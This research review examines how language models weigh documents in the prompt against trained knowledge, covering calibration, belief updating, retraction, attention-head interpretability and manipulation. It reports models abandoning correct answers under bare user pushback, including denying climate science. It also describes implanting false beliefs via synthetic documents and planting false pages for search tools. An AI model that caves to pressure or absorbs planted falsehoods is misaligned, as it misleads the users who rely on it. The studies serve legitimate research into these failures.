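Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, found that models often don't indicate when they are unsure which source is right. They gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, with web documents that supported the right answer, the wrong answer or both. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

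| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15 points |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 6 points |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 46 points |
| Both, correct first | 82.5% | 8 points |
| Both, incorrect first | 71.4% | 17 points |

With only the incorrect document, a right answer had a 48 percent chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one, about the same as a coin toss. Adding an incorrect document to a correct one lowered confidence by only 5 to 6 points, while accuracy fell by 9 to 20 points.

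Han and colleagues got better results by combining confidence with a separate detector, which they trained to recognize confidently wrong answers. When all the documents were incorrect, accuracy on the quarter of questions that each method ranked safest to answer was 33 points higher with the combined score than with confidence alone. But they trained a separate detector for each row of the table, and in real use no one knows in advance which row applies. A detector trained on other rows did no better than chance when the documents were all incorrect.

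A model's stated confidence can differ from these probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, while 79 percent of their answers were right. The questions did not involve contradicting documents, so the result doesn't show whether stated confidence falls enough when a document contradicts a trained belief.

### When disclosure helps the user

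In May 2024 a search engine's AI advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum thread. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that the model had learned otherwise in training, but its answer didn't show this. If the reply had named the source and mentioned the disagreement, readers could have seen the problem at once.

Wang and colleagues would let the user choose between the answers. That is sensible when the model has no good basis for choosing, but it often has one. By the earlier calculation, if two independent pages name Reyes, there is a 90 percent chance that he is the director and a 9 percent chance that Lind is. Presenting the two names as equally likely would misinform the user, who probably has less information about the sources than the model does.

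Pham and Tran offer a rule for when a model should answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, so the model should answer only if *q* is above 50 percent. In the museum example, the model should name Lind if she is 78 percent likely, and abstain if Lind and Reyes are each 46 percent likely. If a wrong answer scores −3 instead, the threshold rises to 75 percent.

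A model can report that its sources disagree and still give an answer. Pham and Tran's system first has the model write down relevant facts from memory. It then reports what is in the document, the model's own knowledge and how the two relate, and gives a conclusion. On questions that Qwen3.5 could answer unaided, it got only 8.2 percent right when given a wrong document and an ordinary prompt, compared with 67 percent when it also had its notes.

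A model can also report a conflict when the document is right. Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally did this with documents written to support the correct answer, though some of those documents may have contained other errors. Even if false alarms are rare, they can outnumber correct warnings when most documents are right. Suppose one document in ten is wrong, and a model flags 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. Out of 100 documents, it would flag 6 wrong ones and 9 right ones. If most warnings are mistaken, users might soon stop reading them.

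## When a model revises a belief, is the revision the right size and does it spread?

Suppose a model reads the page about Tomas Reyes and changes its answer. It may have made a peripheral change, such as treating Reyes and Lind as co-directors, or a theory change, in which Lind becomes the former director. Either way, it may become much surer of Reyes than one page justifies, or it may name him as director and then draft a letter for Lind to sign.

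By the earlier calculation, one page should raise the probability a model assigns to Reyes from below 1 percent to 19 percent if the model's memory is reliable. Jumping to 90 percent would be too large a revision, and stopping at 1 percent would be too small.

### Do updates agree with Bayes' theorem?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models update in line with their own probabilities. In one of their examples, a speaker's favorite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The researchers measured how probable a model found each name before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for "social observers." In separate runs, they gave the model the author first and measured how probable it then found that remark. If the model finds the remark three times as likely from an Austen reader, the remark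 should triple the odds on Austen. In logarithms, the two quantities to compare are:

expected update = log [P(remark given Austen) / P(remark given Shakespeare)]

observed update = log [P(Austen given remark) / P(Shakespeare given remark)] − log [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)]

When a perfect Bayesian sees new evidence, its belief changes by exactly the amount Bayes' theorem implies. Imran and colleagues calculated the actual and implied changes for language models across 6,460 test combinations, and called the correlation between the two the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. Larger models were generally more consistent, with the coefficient rising from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters.

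However, every model updated too little. Observed updates grew only 0.30 to 0.48 times as fast as expected ones. Even at 0.48, a page that should multiply the odds on Reyes by 41 would multiply them by about 6. The most consistent model still moved in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases.

Imran and colleagues could not explain the small updates. Part of the cause may be statistical, because the probability of a whole sentence is a noisy measure of the evidence it carries, and noise in the expected update makes its relationship to the actual update look weaker than it is. The models also had not been trained as chat assistants. The test measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that wrongly treats forged pages as strong evidence could still get a perfect score.

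### Sticking to an answer, and giving in to advice

Models with chat training can err in the opposite direction. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told the model that another model, which they had invented, had given the same answer, the opposite answer or an answer they didn't reveal. They varied this adviser's stated accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the rest they replaced it with "xx."

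Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, those rates rose to 39.2 and 85.0 percent. Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer, although it gave the model no new information.

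With its first answer hidden, the model reduced its confidence after opposing advice 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule justified. After supporting advice, it adjusted its confidence by 1.1 times the justified amount, which is close to correct. The overreaction is clearest in the confidence levels at which the model switched answers. With two options, an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the reasoner is.

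| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50 percent accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should never change the model's answer. Gemma usually followed the advice anyway, unless its confidence in its own answer was at least 77 percent.

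When the model could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, the two biases partly cancelled out. Its final confidence averaged about 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. A model can therefore end up with roughly the right confidence by making two opposite mistakes.

Kumaran and colleagues also investigated why a visible answer matters. When they inserted a wrong answer to a simple task as the model's own, the model corrected it about three quarters of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. When they attributed the visible answer to a different model, the bias disappeared. This is better evidence for Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that models defend an answer more after giving it themselves, because the comparison mainly changed who had supposedly given the answer.

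GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see, and GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences makes models defer too much to disagreement. This could help explain why the models without chat training updated too little, but the comparison is weak because the two experiments used different evidence and measures.

### Overreacting to new results

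In both experiments, the model received a single piece of evidence, whereas *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed beliefs over ten rounds of experiments. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the best combination of ingredients or conditions for tasks such as speeding up a reaction or improving a protein. In each round, the models chose a few combinations to test, and the researchers looked up the results in published data. Some prompts gave the real chemical names, some gave only generic labels and chemical properties, and some disguised the whole task with unrelated words, such as makes of car.

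Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round and estimated the probability the first model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. Nobody knew what an ideal reasoner would believe about these chemicals, so the researchers relied on two properties that a rational reasoner's beliefs must have on average.

One sign that a reasoner's updates are the right size is that it can't predict the direction of the next one. If its high probabilities tend to fall and its low ones tend to rise, it is going too far each time and then correcting itself. The Martingale score measures this as the slope of the line relating each update to the belief before it. A negative slope indicates overreaction, and a positive one indicates entrenchment.

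The other is that, on average, beliefs should move only as much as uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose only Reyes and Lind could be the director, and a model's probability for Reyes goes from 50 to 90 percent and back to 50. Each step adds 0.32 to the movement, for a total of 0.64, but the model ends up as uncertain as it began. This can happen to a rational reasoner in a single case, but a reasoner whose beliefs move more than uncertainty falls on average is overreacting.

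By both measures, all five models overreacted with all three kinds of prompt. The first update was about three times as large as later ones, which suggests that the first results overwrote most of what the models had believed. Errors in measuring beliefs can look like overreaction because they make steady beliefs appear to jump. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and confirmed that a simulated rational reasoner then scored close to zero. They also found overreaction when they inferred the models' beliefs from their choices instead of their reasoning.

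This seems to conflict with the agents that left results unused or kept their original answer after researchers reversed the evidence. The setting probably explains much of the difference. Akke and colleagues listed all earlier results in every prompt and asked for the next experiments, so the results were hard to overlook. An agent on a longer task can run a simulation and never return to its output. The chemistry models also mostly didn't know the best combination in advance, whereas Zhang and Li's biology agents already had a familiar answer. Gemma's behavior shows how one model could both accept and resist evidence, since it gave in easily below a certain level of confidence and abruptly became resistant above it.

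Models can also overreact to the data they have while avoiding the data that would correct them. In one of the chemistry tasks, the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) was the obscure CgMe-PPh. With real names in the prompt, CgMe-PPh made up 5.6 percent of GPT-5.4's selections, and the far better-known X-Phos made up 63.3 percent. With the names disguised, the shares were 48.5 percent and 12.3 percent. The model kept its trained preference when it saw real names because it collected so little evidence against that preference, and in a fifth of those attempts it never mentioned CgMe-PPh at all.

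Akke and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an earlier finding that models did no worse when researchers shuffled the experimental results. In their own tests, models chose combinations close to those listed in the prompt. Shuffling the results leaves the same combinations on the list, so models may search the same area as before. They can therefore seem indifferent to the data even though the list strongly affects their choices. When Akke and colleagues removed the list and gave the results only to a statistical tool that the models could use, the models chose more informative combinations.

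### Does the new fact reach its consequences?

If Reyes has replaced Lind, he should now sign the museum's letters, and Lind should no longer appear as its director. If the page doesn't mention what she does now, the model should leave that open instead of inventing a job for her. The museum's founding date should stay the same. These further answers also help separate theory change from peripheral change, because a model that treats the museum as having two directors may answer "Reyes" when asked who runs it but still put Lind's name on half the letters.

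In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects and tested six kinds of question about them. They compared methods that edit a model's weights with a simpler method that put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that." They scored only cases where the model accepted the new fact and had answered the related question correctly beforehand. The table shows how GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did when the prompt contained false facts about well-known subjects. The museum questions are invented equivalents of those in the study.

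| What the question tests | In the museum example | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which museum does Reyes direct? | 31% |
| Facts about the new person | Where was the museum's director born? | 86% |
| Facts reached through something else | Who directs the museum that owns a certain ship? | 66% |
| Other names for the subject | Who directs the museum, called by its Norwegian name? | 100% |
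| Other values that should remain | Who else is on the board after a new member joins? | 100% |
| Unrelated facts | When did the museum open? | 84% |

Editing the weights worked less well, with average accuracies of 38 to 66 percent across models. Putting a fact in the prompt therefore spread it further than writing it into the weights with these methods, but even with the fact in the prompt, the models missed many of its logical consequences.

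In a sample of 200 errors that the LLaMA model made with the new fact in its prompt, 71 percent were replies such as "unknown," only 11 percent repeated the old answer, and the rest were wrong in some other way. Declining to answer would be right for Lind's new job, but the model could have worked out the answers to these questions. The word "imagine" also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may go along with a supposition without accepting it.

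Later work has tested longer chains of reasoning. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), earlier research found that edited facts spread less well as the number of reasoning steps increases. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested this with true facts that models lacked. They wrote 1,500 questions in general knowledge, programming and mathematics, each requiring about four or five facts. One question is where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model will get this wrong if it still treats Rishi Sunak as prime minister.

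The researchers first asked each model about every fact ten times. If the correct answer wasn't the most common one, they counted the fact as missing and supplied it in the prompt. Supplying the missing facts helped surprisingly little, and sometimes the models did worse than without them. Performance fell further as the researchers added more facts. Some models failed to use the new facts in their reasoning, while others used them and then made a mistake in a later step.

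Not all of these failures come from the model holding on to an old belief. A fact counted as missing even if the model had no definite belief about it, and many of the added facts belonged to other questions, so they could have distracted the model. Feng and colleagues show that supplying a correct fact doesn't ensure a correct conclusion, but their results don't establish how much of the problem is due to the old belief.

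*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) provides more direct evidence that memory interferes. The researchers asked models to suppose something that contradicted what they had learned, and to answer questions that required combining it with other learned facts. Models often answered from memory alone. This is consistent with Cohen and colleagues finding few old answers among the models' errors, because they had already excluded cases where the model didn't accept the new fact.

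### When the support disappears

A model that has switched its answer from Lind to Reyes may later learn that one of its sources was unreliable. Whether it should switch back depends on what evidence remains. If two independent pages named Reyes and the user withdraws one, a model with a reliable memory should go back to Lind, but if its memory is old, the remaining page is enough to justify keeping "Reyes."

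Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open models on both situations. In their simplest task, a model must choose from three candidates the one with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose candidate B has priority and the user then withdraws it. B is still the right choice if it also has the highest score, but the answer should change if another candidate scores higher.

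All the models answered correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, their accuracy averaged 93.1 percent when the answer should have changed but only 46.7 percent when it should have stayed the same, because they often abandoned a candidate who still had the best score. Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in only 17 percent of these cases, while Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 91 percent.

On two sets of logic problems, models also did worse when the answer should stay the same than when it should change. On a test of tracking changing situations, they did slightly worse when the answer should change. Models got many of these problems wrong even before the withdrawal, so the simple task gives the clearest evidence.

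The models seem to treat losing a reason for a conclusion as a reason against it. After the user withdrew one candidate's priority, some of their written reasoning left that candidate out and compared only the other two. When models were allowed to reason briefly, they kept the right answer 74.5 percent of the time, up from 46.7 percent. Asking the same question again may suggest that the first answer was wrong, but this can't be the whole explanation, because instructions to judge independently, without assuming that the answer should change, raised accuracy on the simple task by only 9.4 points in the five models that received them. Training helped much more than these instructions, mainly on the kind of task the models had practiced.

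An earlier benchmark, Belief-R, also tests whether models keep a conclusion when they should. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) based it on a psychological experiment. The model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads another condition for her studying late. If the condition is that the library stays open, most people treat it as an extra requirement and conclude that she may or may not study there. If it is that she has textbooks to read, they treat it as another reason to study and keep the first conclusion.

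The benchmark's score, BREU, is the average of two accuracies:

BREU = (accuracy when the conclusion should change + accuracy when it should stay) / 2

The best of about 30 models scored around 50 percent. A program that never changed its conclusion would also score 50, because it would get 100 percent on one half and 0 on the other. A program that always switched to "may or may not" would score 50 too. Models that did better at updating their conclusions usually did worse at keeping them, which a single accuracy figure could have hidden.

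However, the low scores are partly open to dispute. The task is to say what must follow if all the statements are true. Logically, the first two statements guarantee that the woman will study late, regardless of the library's hours. A model that kept this conclusion may have been following the instructions more literally than the people who labeled the answers. Park and colleagues avoid this problem in their simple task by stating the rule for choosing a candidate.

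### What theory change means when the weights stay fixed

Theory change from a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation. A reasonable standard is that the page has produced it if, until the conversation ends, the model:

- names Reyes when the user rewords the question, without an instruction to follow the page;
- draws the consequences, including that Lind no longer directs the museum;
- leaves unrelated facts alone; and
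- keeps its answer if the user merely expresses doubt, but reconsiders if the page turns out to be unreliable.

It would be best to test each of these in a separate copy of the conversation. Otherwise the model's earlier answers are in its context, and Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that this alone may make it stick to them.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) compared several ways of making models believe false facts, including putting the fact in the prompt. The most effective was to train the model on many generated documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. Only this method produced beliefs that spread to related questions, survived challenges and resembled ordinary knowledge inside the model. It worked even when the original model rated the documents as highly likely to be AI-generated.

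Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same effect from a prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. This "belief rate" rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

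The trained model used facts from its prompt in estimates and predictions nearly as often as models trained on those specific facts. It was more likely than those models to abandon the facts when a user asked whether it was sure and then cited authorities who contradicted them. In one case it invented supporting evidence and dismissed the truth as outdated, so a new fact can spread too far as well as not far enough.

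Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as a failure if it mentioned the prompt as its source, so the original model's 9 percent doesn't mean that it ignored the other facts. They wanted the model to treat the facts as its own knowledge, for use in safety tests. Someone asking about the museum is better off with a model that answers "Reyes" and cites the page. If the page turns out to be a forgery, the user knows which source to discard and can start again without it, whereas removing a belief from the weights would take more training.

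## What inside the model decides between prompt and memory?

When a model has read the page about Tomas Reyes and is about to name the director, "Reyes" and "Lind" are both candidates for the next word. Researchers have looked inside small open models for the parts that favor each candidate, and altered those parts to see whether the answer changes.

### How two answers compete for one word

Researchers use the term "residual stream" for the list of numbers that attention heads and MLPs build up for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every word it knows. For any two words, the odds depend only on the gap between their scores:

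P(Lind) / P(Reyes) = exp(score of Lind − score of Reyes)

Because the outputs of heads and MLPs are added together, researchers can estimate how much each one contributes to the gap between the two names' scores. Suppose the scores are tied until late in the network, and treat each name as a single token. Heads carrying remembered information then add 3 to Lind's score, heads copying from the prompt add 4 to Reyes's, and one more head subtracts 2 from Reyes's. Lind ends up 1 ahead, which makes her about 2.7 times as likely as Reyes. Without that last head, Reyes would be about 2.7 times as likely as Lind.

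Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, worked out the order of events in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1,200 attention heads. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and disabled different parts of the model in turn. Their results suggest three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add related information to the words of the prompt, including "France" and "Rome."
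2. Attention heads carry the question to the last token, starting with the relation ("capital of") and then the country.
3. In the later layers, some heads bring "Paris" to the last token by way of the word "France," while others copy "Rome" from the false sentence.

The prompt's answer and the memorized answer conflict only in the third step. Fouilhé and colleagues found similar timing in all the model families they tested, with the probabilities of the two answers separating clearly only in the second half of the network.

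A model recalls a fact by adding up several contributions. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), when a model completes a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, some attention heads respond to the athlete's name and bring up facts about that person, even irrelevant ones. Others respond to "plays the sport of" and bring up many sports, so the right answer gets support from both groups.

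However, an answer that matches a model's memory may not come from memory. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence as well as the false one, it gave the true capital 97.6 percent of the time, but it copied the name from the true sentence instead of recalling it. Copying may therefore partly explain the higher memorization ratios that Xie and colleagues found when they supplied a passage for each side.

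### Turning heads up and down

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, changed the answers of Pythia-1.4B by altering one of its 384 attention heads. They chose a head that favored the memorized capital city over the one in the prompt and multiplied its output by −0.7, so that it lowered the scores it had raised. Memorized answers fell from 43 to 4 percent, and answers from the prompt rose to 86.2 percent. Shifting the model toward memory was much harder, and strengthening the same head raised memorized answers only to 50 percent.

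This head turned out to promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues altered it in the same way on a broader set of facts, such as which company makes a product, answers from memory and answers from the prompt both became less common. The head affects answers about capitals, but it doesn't control in general whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, two attention heads strongly favored "Apple" by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, rather than by raising the score of "Apple." When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the model repeated that word much less often.

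Jin and colleagues altered more heads at once. To measure what a head contributed, they replaced the false answer in the prompt with a meaningless token and recorded the head's output. They then inserted this output into a normal run, held the other heads fixed, and checked how the scores changed. Finally, they switched off the heads that worked against the answer they wanted.

| Study | Model | Alteration | Result |
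|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Reversed one head | Answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86% |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Strengthened two attention values | Answers from memory rose from 4% to 50% |
| Ortu and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Strengthened three attention values | Answers from memory rose from 30% to 50% |
| Jin and colleagues | Average of eight models | Switched off heads favoring the prompt | Answers from memory rose from 50% to 94% |
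| Jin and colleagues | Average of eight models | Switched off heads favoring memory | Answers from the prompt rose from 50% to 89% |

These small alterations had large effects, which shows that the heads help cause the answers. But Jin and colleagues did not test what other abilities the models lost with the heads switched off.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment by Ortu and colleagues and found that GPT-2 small knew the true answer for only about half of the original prompts. After they corrected this, the main result held, and the alteration raised the share of answers from memory from 5 to 46 percent. However, more than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, where a product's name often contains its maker's, as in "Honda Aviator." On most other subjects, the model still usually gave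 the false answer after the alteration.

Rewording the prompt worked about as well as altering the heads. When the second sentence was a question instead of a repetition of the false statement, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8 percent of the time without any change to the heads. Combining the two methods nearly eliminated the false answers, but lowering the score of a false word doesn't supply the right one, and about 1,400 of 4,329 prompts then got an answer that was neither true nor the one in the prompt.

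The method also worked poorly on a newer model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues switched off the head that most favored the prompt and strengthened the two that most favored memory. The share of answers that came from memory rose only from 15 to 22 percent. More heads may be involved in this model, or the method for finding the important heads may have missed them.

### Heads that change roles

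Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same attention head can support both the memorized answer and the prompt's answer, whereas the early studies had assigned each head to one or the other. Li and colleagues gave Gemma 2B false capitals, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph with supporting evidence, and removed heads one at a time. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in the single-sentence version.

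| Head removed | Prompt's answer, one sentence | Prompt's answer, paragraph | Memory's answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | +7 |

When the prompt stated the falsehood in one sentence, removing any of these four heads made the model more likely to repeat it, so all four supported memory. When the prompt used the paragraph, the last two heads supported the prompt, even though the question and the false answer were of the same kind.

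Li and colleagues explain this by noting that each head works on what earlier layers pass to it, so altering one head changes the input of later ones. With the paragraph in the prompt, the memorized answer had a probability of 3 percent. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 12 percent and removing the top three raised it to 24 percent, but removing the top ten raised it only to 14 percent.

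They also proved that a single head can do both jobs in a simplified model with two layers and one head in each. The second head can attend to the word it should copy, with strength *C*₁, or to the subject of the question, with strength *C*₂. It turns what it finds into an answer with strength *C*₃ for copying and *C*₄ for recall. The model gives the remembered answer if:

exp(*C*₁) × *C*₃ < exp(*C*₂) × *C*₄

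The second head needs the first in order to copy from the prompt. If the first is removed, the second recalls the answer from memory instead. An engineer who labeled both as copying heads and removed them together would therefore lose the remembered answer too.

Their remedy uses only heads that have the same effect in every kind of prompt, and runs the model twice. The first run records the output of the chosen heads, and the second adds scaled copies of it, so that changing one head doesn't distort the measurement of another. Across six kinds of fact, this raised Gemma's accuracy from 11.3 to 75.3 percent when the prompt contained a false sentence, and from 0.2 to 73.4 percent when it contained a false paragraph. Some heads are therefore consistent enough to be useful, even though others change roles.

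### A single direction for relying on the prompt

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the choice between prompt and memory in the residual stream instead of in particular heads. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of prompts that were identical except for an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. When they copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other, the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer itself became prominent only later, and layer 24 apparently supplied either the remembered name or the name from the prompt.

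This suggested that the model first represents which source to use and then fetches the answer. Minder and colleagues searched the residual stream after layer 16 for a single direction that carries the choice. A direction is a fixed pattern across the list of numbers, and the model's state has one value along it. If *h* is the state and *u* is the direction, with length 1, they replaced the state with:

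*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

The middle term removes the state's current value along the direction, and the last term sets it to *c*. The experiments used *c* = 6 to steer the model toward the prompt and *c* = −6 to steer it toward memory, leaving the rest of the state unchanged.

A pair counted as correct only if the model gave the prompt's answer with one setting and the remembered answer with the other. With the instructions removed from the prompt, the altered model got 83 percent of pairs right, compared with 95 percent for the unaltered model with instructions. The same direction worked on 73 percent of pairs in the version of Llama without the extra training, so the training probably did not create it. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B had comparable directions of their own.

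This is strong evidence that the direction can control the answer, but weaker evidence that models normally use it to judge whether a document is right. The researchers found the direction using explicit instructions about which source to follow, so it may partly represent obedience to such instructions. They also report that control worked better when the model could copy an answer from the prompt than when it had to reason from a new fact.

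Heads can switch roles from prompt to prompt even if a single direction controls the choice between prompt and memory, because that direction is part of the state each head receives. Layer 24 in Llama may be an example, if the answer it supplies depends on the value that earlier layers have set along the direction. If this is right, the choice is easier to control in the residual stream than by removing heads, because many heads respond to the same signal.

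This reconciliation is plausible but unproven. Li and colleagues studied role switching mainly in a smaller model, and with no instruction about which source to use. A good test would replace a false sentence with a false paragraph, measure the value along the direction, and check whether resetting that value returns the heads to their earlier roles.

### Detecting a conflict and steering the answer

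Models often need to update what they know about programming, because developers remove functions after a model's training cutoff. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 models that a Python function or operator they would normally use no longer worked. Even the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, used the removed function in 83 percent of its answers.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect conflicts from the residual stream, with separate probes for programming tasks and for questions about capitals and Olympic winners. In the final layers, the probes were 98 to 100 percent accurate on new examples of the task they were trained on. The accuracy on the questions is less impressive than it looks because about two thirds of those examples were conflicts, so a probe that always reported a conflict would score about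 67 percent.

When Bae and colleagues applied the question-answering probes to programming tasks, accuracy was close to 50 percent in most layers. It reached 80.65 percent in one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model but fell to 28 percent in one layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, where the probe was usually wrong about whether there was a conflict. A high score in the best of 32 layers in one model is weak evidence that models represent conflict in a general way. The data also seem to contrast conflicting prompts with true ones, so the probe may detect a false statement, or just its wording, without indicating which source the model will follow.

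To steer the models, the researchers calculated the difference in average internal state between conflicting and ordinary prompts, then added or subtracted the part of it along the probe's direction. They measured how often steering made an answer follow the desired source when it had not before. The average success rate ranged from 0 to 23 percent, depending on the model and task. It was 12.6 percent when they used a probe trained on questions to steer programming in the largest model. The paper's abstract describes this figure as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results list it as the success rate itself.

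Minder and colleagues probably had more success because they searched for a direction that changes the answer, whereas Bae and colleagues used one that indicates a conflict. Augenstein reports that her group compared methods for managing how models use context, from prompting to altering the model's internals, and found that none was clearly the best.

### Overlooking a claim and rejecting it

These studies mostly explain why a model gives one name rather than another, which doesn't identify the response. But they do show two ways a model could read the page about Reyes and still answer "Lind." The name "Reyes" may never reach the last token, which resembles overlooking the page. Jin and colleagues imitated this by blocking attention to the false answer, which made the remembered one more likely. Or the name may reach the last token, where other heads lower its score, as they did with "Google"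 in GPT-2 small. This is closer to rejecting the page.

Rejection in Chinn and Brewer's sense requires a reason, and suppression alone doesn't supply one. Ortu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the same two heads generally suppress copying in GPT-2 small. Their own experiment doesn't show that the heads respond to a statement being false or its source being unreliable. A head that always discourages repetition would also suppress a true statement that the model had mistakenly learned was false.

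The direction found by Minder and colleagues doesn't distinguish the responses either. Setting it toward memory gives "Lind" whether the response is best described as ignoring, rejection or exclusion. A middle value might correspond to professed uncertainty or might make the answer erratic. Answering that Reyes and Lind are co-directors requires combining the two sources, but the experiment rewarded only choosing between them.

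The experiments are also limited because they used short answers, whereas many current models reason at length first. Fouilhé and colleagues included models trained to reason, but their main test scored only the first ten tokens of output. Once a model has written "the page is probably mistaken, so the director is Lind," that sentence is in its context, and the model can copy "Lind" from it into the final answer. GPT-2 XL similarly copied the true capital from the prompt instead of recalling it.

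The heads active at the final word might then reveal little about why the model chose Lind. One search in December 2026 found no study of how models work internally when they reason at length about such a conflict, which is weak evidence that none exists. An informative study would have to alter the model at the point where its reasoning first assesses the page, then check whether both the assessment and the answer change.

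## When does resistance protect a model from manipulation, and can it be trained?

Suppose Mara Lind really does direct the museum, and a model answers "Mara Lind." Other people can put pressure on this true belief in three ways:

- A user replies, "I don't think that's right," without giving a reason.
- A user argues that Tomas Reyes is the director, using reasons, claimed credentials or an emotional appeal.
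- Someone publishes false pages about Reyes where the model's search tool will find them.

In the last case, the user usually doesn't know about the pressure and may be the person the pages are meant to deceive. A model that never changed its answer would resist all of this pressure, but nobody could correct it if Reyes really had taken over.

### When a user simply disagrees

A user's objection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because people object only somewhat more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose users object to 60 percent of a model's wrong answers and 20 percent of its right ones. If the model was 95 percent sure that the answer was Lind, an objection should lower this to about 86 percent. The model shouldn't switch answers because of this drop, though it may have reason to check. If the same user objects again without adding anything new, the probability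 should hardly change, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not they are right.

Models give in far more easily than this. For a report published in November 2026, researchers at UNESCO and University College London challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), all of the models gave in, and some eventually denied that climate change is mainly due to carbon dioxide. About eight in ten of the changed answers changed as soon as the user disagreed. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

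"Eight in ten" is not the share of all answers that the models abandoned. A model that starts with 90 percent of its answers right and loses 33 percentage points has abandoned a little over a third of its right answers. The finding that none held out therefore seems to mean that no model kept all its right answers, which is still a bad result.

The study is less informative about fabricated evidence because the researchers used it last, after the answers that were easiest to change had already changed. Fabricated evidence might do much more damage if a user opened with it.

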